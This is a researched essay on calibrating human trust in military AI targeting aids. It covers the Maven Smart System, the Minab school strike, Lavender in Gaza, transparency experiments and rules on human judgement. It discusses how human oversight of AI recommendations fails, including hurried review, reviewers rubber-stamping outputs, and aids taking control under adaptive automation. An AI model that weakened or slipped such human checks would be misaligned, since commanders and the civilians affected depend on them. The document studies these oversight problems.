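An operator who wants to check each of eight drones every 30 seconds can spend only about four seconds on each visit. Distrust may change how the operator divides their attention among the drones, but not how much attention they have.

### Four drones against eight

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested people with two sizes of drone team. They cite earlier research that put the limit for active control at about four drones. They also cite a 2006 study by Cummings and colleagues as evidence that operators lose trust when drones become less reliable, and that the effect grows with the number of drones.

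The study's 28 participants, 11 of whom had served in the military, directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight drones over an area about twice as large. The system suggested flight paths, alternating every three minutes between good paths and poor ones that might cross smoke or leave the search area. Participants could inspect a suggestion, or accept or reject a whole set without looking.

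Operators found 91% of the survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. Their reported trust and their responses to the suggestions did not differ detectably between the two conditions.

Operators interacted with each drone less often when they had eight drones than when they had four, averaging 5.4 interactions per mission instead of 8.6, or about one every 135 seconds instead of one every 84 seconds. Yet they did not report more trust in the system's advice. The larger area may explain some of the drop in interactions, since a drone on a longer route needs new instructions less often.

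The participants still had time to check most of the advice, inspecting 81% of 841 sets of suggestions. After inspection, they accepted 71% of the good suggestions and 26% of the poor ones. Each mission presented only about eight sets, and Hartzler and colleagues attribute the frequent checking to the fairly low workload. They expect continuous overload would force people to accept even advice they distrust, but their experiment did not test this.

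Participants rejected 96 of the sets they did not inspect and accepted only 23. This suggests that a lack of time prevents people from checking but does not determine whether they accept or reject what they haven't checked. These participants could reject a flight path and plan their own with little consequence. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile cannot safely reject the computer's warning. An analyst reviewing a list of proposed targets usually can reject one safely, unless the target is about to attack or the analyst has orders to keep strikes moving.

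### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, built by the data analysis company Palantir, is the US military's main software for AI-assisted targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map-based display that replaced eight or nine separate systems. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data, including drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals.

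Image-recognition programs search the video and pictures for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could attack it by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. The software can also rank the options. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, let users ask questions in ordinary English, and they search for patterns across thousands of earlier detections.

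Users therefore review several kinds of output, and each needs a different check. An image label identifies an object as, for example, a launcher, and an analyst can check it against the picture or another sensor's data. A proposed target also depends on what the place is used for, which a picture may not show. A recommended weapon depends on both the label and the presumed use being right. According to CSIS, analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and the software makes that "quick and straightforward".

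In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Maven in its early years, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Commanders can use the time that software saves to have each target studied for longer or to process more targets. Suppose a target once took an analyst 100 minutes, with 97 spent collecting information and three analysing it, the split Cukor describes. If software cuts the collecting to seven minutes, the analyst could study that target for 93 minutes, or process ten targets in the same 100 minutes and still give each only three minutes of analysis. CSIS considers that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That is possible, but it depends on how much of the saved time goes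 to analysis.

A system can also detect a vehicle correctly without showing who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The detection did not establish who was in the vehicle, and the commander had to decide during a raid a few hundred metres away.

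### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed.

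A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that would be the time available to check each target only if a single team had reviewed them all, one after another, on the day of the strikes. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each.

Reviews may also have started before the war. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the US military compiles target lists over decades, military lawyers scrutinize them, and another review follows 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the same 20 teams had spread the final reviews over 48 hours, they would have had nearly an hour for each target. The number of teams is invented in both calculations because public accounts of the campaign do not give the number of reviewers or the time they took.

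The average also doesn't show how reviewers divided their time. They might have spent hours on a command bunker in a city and seconds on an isolated radar that they had watched for years. So the strike rate is weak evidence of whether they checked the targets.

Some informed observers think the review time was too short. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told *Newsweek* that operators' time to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Neither warning includes measured review times.

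### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts range from 156 to about 180 deaths.

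The Pentagon had still not published its investigation on 26 November, according to O'Connor, although the head of Central Command had said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). President Trump, who had not read the report, told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us", according to AP (2026). US officials had said otherwise in private since March. That month, the Washington Post (2026) and other newspapers reported that a preliminary inquiry blamed the United States and pointed to outdated targeting data. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's investigation had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike.

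The school stood on or beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Accounts from unnamed sources agree that the underlying mistake was that US records still listed the site as a military facility. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that even Iranian business listings included the school. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

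The sources disagree about how far trust in Maven contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintained the target lists, and said that AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. In October, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes' summary, that Maven had recommended the school's site as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

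The October account deserves more weight because it is later and comes from people closer to the investigation, but it is compatible with much of the earlier one. If Maven took the site's military label from the old record, its recommendation repeated a human mistake. A reviewer who checked the recommendation against the record would have found that they agreed, although both rested on the same outdated information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar problem, because the computer had already factored the missing transponder reply into its label.

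More time with the same display might therefore not have saved the school. The reviewer needed evidence from outside the record, such as a comparison of old and new satellite images or an internet search. Albergotti notes that image-comparison software was available if a reviewer flagged a site as doubtful, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post that nobody had cross-checked the target with the Israeli military.

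David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision. No published account contradicts him, but his view doesn't settle whether that person had a realistic chance of discovering the mistake. Unlike an incoming missile, the compound was a fixed site that had been on a list for a long time, so the military could have postponed the strike to examine it again. An individual reviewer may still have had little time, but that limit would have come from their own side's plan.

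### Twenty seconds for a name

The length of human review is also in dispute in Israel's war in Gaza. Lavender is an Israeli system that searches large databases to help identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* interviewed Israeli intelligence officers and reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A check like that could not catch a man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas.

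The Israeli military rejected this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military in a footnote to their West Point study. They call the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect" and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They base this on a 2024 news report and do not say how long a review took, so the footnote does not settle the question. Practice may also have varied between units, or between targets who were senior commanders and those who were low-ranking suspects.

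The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. As with any warning aid, a lower threshold for marking people as suspects produces more false alarms, so the commanders who set it determine how many mistakes reach the reviewers. If commanders also specify which checks to make, a reviewer who completes them in 20 seconds is following an order and may or may not trust the software. Even if reviews took much longer, the threshold would still have determined how many wrong names the reviewers had to find.

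### What the Somalia analysis can show

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can make strikes more accurate, which would reduce the harm from relying on it in a hurry. Shabibi examines this claim in Somalia, in an article that the monitoring group Airwars published with *The Intercept* in November 2026. Maven's developers trained its image-recognition programs on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country before the system arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed.

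The US government keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders cannot directly compare strikes made with and without the software. Shabibi relies on timing instead, and concludes that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and that there is no evidence AI reduced it.

The second conclusion is easier to defend than any claim that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for US strikes in parts of Somalia. More strikes under looser rules could kill more civilians even if the software made each one slightly more accurate. Deaths per strike would be a fairer measure than total deaths, but that rate also depends on whether the targets are remote camps or vehicles in towns. And if Maven assisted only a small share of the strikes, its effect might not be visible in the totals.

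The analysis also covers an early version of the software, and it draws conclusions about civilian harm, not about how long operators spent on each target or how much they trusted the system. Still, it puts some burden of proof on those who say AI has made strikes safer, because the government has the records needed for a better comparison.

### Who decides whether there is time to check?

One view is that tempo and orders force operators to rely on the machine, whatever they think of it. The fan-out arithmetic supports this view, since an operator who has twice as many drones as they can attend to must neglect some. So do cases in which an organisation tells people to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. Pilots rely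 on the flight computer to set the angle needed to clear the deck, even if they distrust it, and correcting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely.

That order is sensible because the computer is better at the task. If the computer were worse, the same order would be dangerous, but pilots who obeyed it would behave the same way. When operators have to rely on an aid, their behaviour is therefore a poor measure of whether they trust it, and a commander cannot take their compliance as evidence that the aid works.

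The opposing view is that calling reliance unavoidable is misleading, because commanders choose the tempo and the error rate they accept. Kahn argues that militaries have unusual control over how their people use technology, through testing, doctrine and training. Militaries also decide how many analysts to employ and how many targets to strike in a day. Feldstein thinks leaders in the Iran war confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Central Command had mostly run out of designated targets by July.

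Commanders can have good reasons to strike quickly. A surprise attack may destroy missiles before the enemy fires them, and leaders and mobile launchers may move if the attack is delayed. These reasons apply much less to a fixed compound that has been on a target list for years. A commander could strike urgent targets on the first day and leave doubtful fixed ones until someone has checked them again, though the later strikes would be less of a surprise.

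Both views can be right about the same strike because they concern different people. An analyst who must process 20 targets an hour cannot check them all, but the officer who set that quota could have set a lower one or assigned more analysts. The second view fits Minab better than it fits a Patriot crew under ballistic missile attack, because a military planning its own strikes sets much of the pace, while the crew has to work at the enemy's.

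Even a hurried analyst can usually choose which targets to check. Suppose a thorough check takes 15 minutes, so the analyst can make four in an hour, and one of the hour's 20 targets is wrong. Checking four at random gives a 20% chance of finding the error. If the analyst knows that old records are less reliable and checks four of the five targets with the oldest records, the chance rises to 80% when the error is among those five. Trust then determines where the analyst looks more than how much they rely on the aid overall. Checking helps only if the analyst can reject a target or send it back without being penalized.

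Commanders' trust also matters. A commander who believes that an aid seldom errs has a reason to assign fewer reviewers, set a faster pace and accept a lower threshold. If that belief is wrong, the analysts face the consequences even if their own trust is well calibrated. Commanders also see less of the evidence than analysts do, and may see only the number of targets struck.

Operators can correct a mistaken belief only if someone finds out what the strikes hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that civilian casualties have often come from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it copies existing practice. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". These checks can happen after the attack, when speed matters less, but they require staff, and more staff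 when a campaign strikes more targets.

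## What brings trust into line with an aid's real reliability?

Learning what a strike hit can correct an operator's mistaken trust in an aid, but only after the strike. Militaries can act earlier by changing what operators see on the screen, how they train, how they share the work with the machine and what they know about its test results.

A good remedy makes operators reject more of an aid's bad advice and accept more of its good advice. Just raising or lowering trust is not enough. A notice on every screen that the aid may be wrong, for example, would probably make operators reject more bad advice, but more good advice too.

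### Three levels of explanation

Researchers call an aid transparent when its operator can tell what it is doing, why, and how reliable it is. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sets out what a transparent aid should display. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes the model's three levels, which follow Endsley's three parts of situation awareness.

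- Level 1 covers the aid's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered.
- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

In air defence, level 1 would give an object a "hostile" label and a place in the queue. Level 2 would add the reasons for the label, such as a steep descent and no transponder reply. This might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado see that the computer had already taken the missing reply into account. Level 3 would add the object's expected arrival time and the chance that the label is wrong.

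Chen and colleagues do not think operators always need all three. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result, although Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this.

### An experiment with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested displays based on this model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, completing eight missions with each of three displays. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made Plan A the wrong choice.

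The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the reasons for them, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also showed where the software's information was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses the rates in Bhaskara's review, with the first row calculated by subtraction. The last column combines the two rates for five missions with right advice and three with wrong advice.

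| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% | About 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | About 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | About 86% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 63%. With the basic display, participants did only slightly better. Adding the reasons helped them judge both right and wrong advice, while adding the uncertainty information mainly helped them reject wrong advice. Mercado and colleagues report that neither addition slowed participants down or increased their workload. Participants also trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, even though they rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

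The supporting facts on the display were always accurate, so the experiment could not show what happens when the recommendation and its supporting facts are both wrong. The software also made mistakes far more often than a good military aid should. If an aid were wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and operators responded at the rates in the last row, they would reject about 10 of the 95 right recommendations and accept 1 of the 5 wrong ones. They would make about 11 errors, compared with 5 if they accepted every recommendation.

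At those rates, human review reduces the number of errors only if the aid is wrong more than about 12% of the time. Operators would probably reject less advice from a better aid. Rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice are also rarely equally serious. Wrongly postponing a strike on a fixed building usually does much less harm than wrongly approving it, but a reviewer who rejects one in ten correct warnings of an incoming missile is dangerous.

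### When more explanation does not help

A 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, had people guide a convoy while software recommended route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the display gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also showed how old that information was, they no longer did significantly better than people who saw no reason. Participants may not have known how much weight to give the information's age, though it ought to be useful.

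Trust ratings in that experiment were lowest with the display that best protected people from wrong advice and highest with the fullest display, though the trend was weak. Dzindolet's students had also come to trust an aid more after an explanation of its errors, whether or not it deserved their trust.

Other results are mixed. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people monitoring a simulated robotic squad member understood the situation better when the display included the robot's predicted outcomes. When the display also included uncertainty information, that advantage was no longer significant. In Lehman's surveillance task, explanations affected neither people's trust nor how often they handed over the task. Lehman suggests that participants may have been too busy to use anything beyond the recommendation. If so, explanations will help least when crews are busy, as in a raid,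 which is also when they most need to notice a wrong label.

An explanation also repeats the aid's mistakes. An aid relying on an outdated record like the one at Minab could give a clear and consistent reason for recommending a school as a target. The date of the record would help the reviewer more than a fuller explanation. Language models can also write a fluent justification that does not describe how they reached the answer.

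### What a confidence score leaves out

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 answers scored at 90% are right. Developers can check this only on cases where they know the right answer, so the result applies to similar cases.

The US Air Force's target recognition program gave its answers confidence scores of 90% on unfamiliar images but got three in four wrong. An operator who required 85% reliability would have accepted those answers. The score would have made matters worse, since an operator without one might have looked at the image.

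Designers could show the tested conditions next to the score, or withhold the score when an image looks unlike the test material. Withholding it requires another program to recognise unfamiliar images, and that program can fail too. Measured results may be more useful than the aid's own estimate. Such results helped participants in the rifle-mounted identification experiment, though they too go out of date when conditions change.

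### Practising with an aid that fails

Crews on duty seldom find out that an aid has missed an attacker. In the simulator, an instructor can stage a miss in every session and then show the crew what they could have noticed.

The complacency experiment with the simulated aircraft gives some support for this, because people kept checking a routine whose reliability visibly varied. But the variation occurred during the task. A crew that has seen ten failures in a simulator may still stop checking after a month of correct labels.

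Staged failures can also make trainees trust an aid too little. Suppose the aid is wrong in 20 of 100 cases during training but in only 5 of 100 on duty. Trainees who judge by what they have seen will think it is 80% reliable. If they use only aids they think are at least 85% reliable, they will reject this one, even though it is 95% reliable on duty and they should use it. Instructors should tell trainees the real error rate and use the staged failures to teach what errors look like and where to find evidence that the aid is wrong.

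Exercises must also reward judgement, which the Patriot crews' rote drills before 2003 did not. If trainers add friendly aircraft that the computer has mislabelled, they can score crews both on firing at a friend and on hesitating over an attacker. Scoring only the first error could produce a crew that is too slow against a missile.

Manual practice helps keep operators' skills from decaying. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. Image analysts could similarly label some pictures with the aid's answers hidden, then learn which of their labels were right. This would also give them a realistic idea of their own accuracy, the *h* in the reliance rule. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to cover general strategies as well as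 set responses.

Commanders need training too, because they set the pace and decide how many people review the output. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that commanders must understand AI systems well enough to challenge them as well as work with them. They based this on existing research and interviews, not a trial of such training, and built on a report by the defence company QinetiQ.

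The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an AI curriculum covering capabilities and limitations, due within 120 days of the memorandum's release on 5 June. A crew cannot work out from general knowledge of AI how its own aid fails. There is also no firm evidence that education prevents automation bias. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians did, but their training may not have been the reason.

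### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hiding the aid's label until the operator has answered preserves a second judgement, which is useful even if the operator is less accurate than the aid.

Suppose the aid is right in 95% of cases and the operator in 80%, each case has two possible answers, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
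|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 760 | 40 |
| Operator wrong | 190 | 10 |

The operator and the aid disagree in 230 cases, which include 40 of the aid's 50 errors. An operator who always stuck to their own answer would do worse than the aid alone, because the aid is right in the other 190. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look for more evidence. The gain from doing so shrinks if the operator and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if both depend on the same outdated record.

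Answering before the aid does is not enough by itself. Participants in the drone experiments answered first and still usually switched to the robot's answer when it disagreed, though they could not reopen the image or ask anyone else. A targeting team could record the analyst's first answer and send any disagreement with the aid to a second analyst with different sources.

Having operators answer before they see the aid's label also means they do much of the work by hand again, which defeats part of the aid's purpose. A team could require this only for fixed sites near civilians, or hide the label in a random tenth of cases. The method can't be used against a ballistic missile that leaves no time for a first answer.

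### Shifting tasks as workload changes

Under adaptive automation, the machine takes on more work when the operator is overloaded and gives it back when things are quiet. Bhaskara describes a model by the researcher Joseph Lyons in which a machine could detect signs of strain or fatigue and recommend a higher level of autonomy, or take control if the operator's condition made the situation unsafe.

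The experiment with Army aviators tested a simple version, in which the computer suggested automation when performance dropped. Automation improved the aviators' scores, but they used it about as much when it was less reliable. So this arrangement can improve performance without making reliance follow reliability more closely.

Returning work to the crew in quiet periods may matter more for trust. A crew that identifies some tracks by hand on a calm night maintains its skill and its awareness of the airspace, at a time when it has time to work slowly. Aegis's separately adjustable settings suit such partial transfers better than Patriot's two main modes.

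Handing tasks to the machine during a raid is more hazardous because the aid does more while the crew checks less. Frequent switching also makes it harder to remember whether the crew or the machine is doing each task. Before the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director lost track of a mode even though people had set it. If the computer changes modes, the crew needs an unmistakable signal and, when there is time, the power to refuse the change.

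### Test results that reach the operator

Operators should learn how reliable an aid is before they use it in combat. Useful test results would include the error rate for each type of answer in each set of conditions, a list of untested conditions, and the software version. A figure such as "95% accurate" provides none of this information. Patriot crews were never trained on the system's known classification errors.

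Small tests give only a rough estimate of reliability. Patriot succeeded five times out of five in its 2017 trials, but a system that succeeds only 55% of the time would do the same in about one such series in 20. Rare errors are even harder to measure. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need some 60,000 friendly flights without a mistaken firing to rule out a rate of one in 20,000, which is roughly what Patriot's record in 2003 suggests.

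Simulation can supply those numbers, but only for conditions that the programmers anticipated. Testers therefore have to keep testing the aid after it is fielded, record near misses as well as accidents, and repeat some tests whenever an update changes how the aid behaves. They should also test the operator and the aid together by planting wrong recommendations and measuring how many the operator catches, as Mercado and colleagues did.

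American policy on testing is inconsistent. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and an AI test range, but it also calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay".

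### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that trained operators be able to readily understand the controls and the system's status.

The directive requires two extra reviews by senior officials for some autonomous weapons, one before development and one before use. An article in War on the Rocks points out that, contrary to a common belief, it does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive governs weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it.

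The White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed it in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would write the human judgement requirement into law. It would also require systems to give operators adequate monitoring data, let them intervene or take manual control, and record how the system selected targets. A related bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require that operators be able to detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the defence bill does not describe what human judgement would look like in practice.

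Allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. States that endorse it agree that personnel who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much training is enough.

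The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons adopted principles in 2019 stating that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In November 2026, governments agreed to begin developing international rules but left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

Inspectors could confirm some of these requirements more easily than others.

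| Requirement | What an inspector could confirm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can stop the system | The control exists and works | Whether a crew would notice an error in time to use it |
| Personnel are trained in the aid's limits | They took the course and passed | Whether they would question a wrong label on duty |
| The system records how it selected a target | The records exist and are complete | Whether the reviewer considered the evidence |
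| People exercise appropriate judgement | Someone approved the attack | Whether that person had grounds for approving it |

A military can reduce these uncertainties among its own personnel. It can plant errors in exercises and record how long reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one. A rule could require a minimum score on such tests, which would be much more precise than the word "appropriate".

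Other governments would find it much harder to check. Patriot uses the same launchers, radar and shelter whether or not an operator gives the order to fire, so a foreign inspector who saw it in semi-automatic mode could not tell how the crew would use it in war. Target records might reveal more, but states have strong reasons to keep them secret.

### Partners instead of supervisors

Some researchers think these remedies start from the wrong model. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee associate supervisory control with an information-processing view, in which the operator needs the right information at the right time. They favour a relational view, in which person and machine depend on each other and trust develops through how each responds to the other over time.

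They accept that operators need good information, but argue that it will not be enough for complex work. People often have to decide without important facts, and too much information can tire them until they hand both the decision and the feeling of responsibility for it to the machine.

Chiou and Lee propose judging machines by their "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as situations change. They list five criteria:

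- Ability: the machine has what it needs for the task, and tells the operator promptly when it does not.
- Human-centred: it anticipates the operator's needs and notices when they have missed something.
- Collaboration: it is clear who is doing which task.
- Contextualisation: the machine keeps track of its surroundings and of changes in its own capabilities.
- Prioritisation: it puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the operator's own.

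An analyst might reject a proposed target because the records for that district are old. A conventional aid might go on to the next item, while a responsive one might prompt the analyst for the reason, flag other targets that depend on the same records and request new images. The analyst would learn something about the responsive aid from how it handled the objection, and the aid's later proposals would improve.

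Balis and O'Neill also argue that the usual insistence on human control is no longer an adequate way to build confidence in military AI, and that more oversight of the technology will not prevent its misuse. They want armed forces to redesign headquarters, careers and decision-making around people and machines working together.

Defenders of supervision can reply that someone must have the authority to stop an attack and must answer for it. A machine cannot take legal responsibility, and calling it a teammate may make it unclear who does. The fifth criterion illustrates this problem, because an aid that puts the commander's goals above the operator's may press ahead when the operator has good reason to hold back.

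They can also question whether trust built through interaction would match an aid's reliability any better. An aid that learns an analyst's habits becomes easier to work with, but it may be just as wrong about what is in a building. After three months with a robot adviser, many cadets still doubted its moral judgement, yet as a group they followed its advice as readily as others followed a human's. A crew also has no time to talk with an aid in the minute before a missile arrives, so it would still need a mode that it understands and can halt.

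Chiou and Lee argue that complete control is unattainable in open-ended situations, so adding supervision for the sake of accountability does not guarantee meaningful control. The Patriot and Vincennes cases support this argument, since people had formal authority over the weapons in both. But neither case shows that a more interactive machine would have prevented the mistakes.

The relational proposal has much less evidence behind it than the transparency research. Chiou and Lee found support for their criteria in existing studies, but had not yet turned the criteria into a scoring tool and tested it on people. A fair comparison would give one group of operators a conventional aid and a similar group a responsive one, plant the same errors in both, and measure how much right advice each group accepted and how much wrong advice it rejected.
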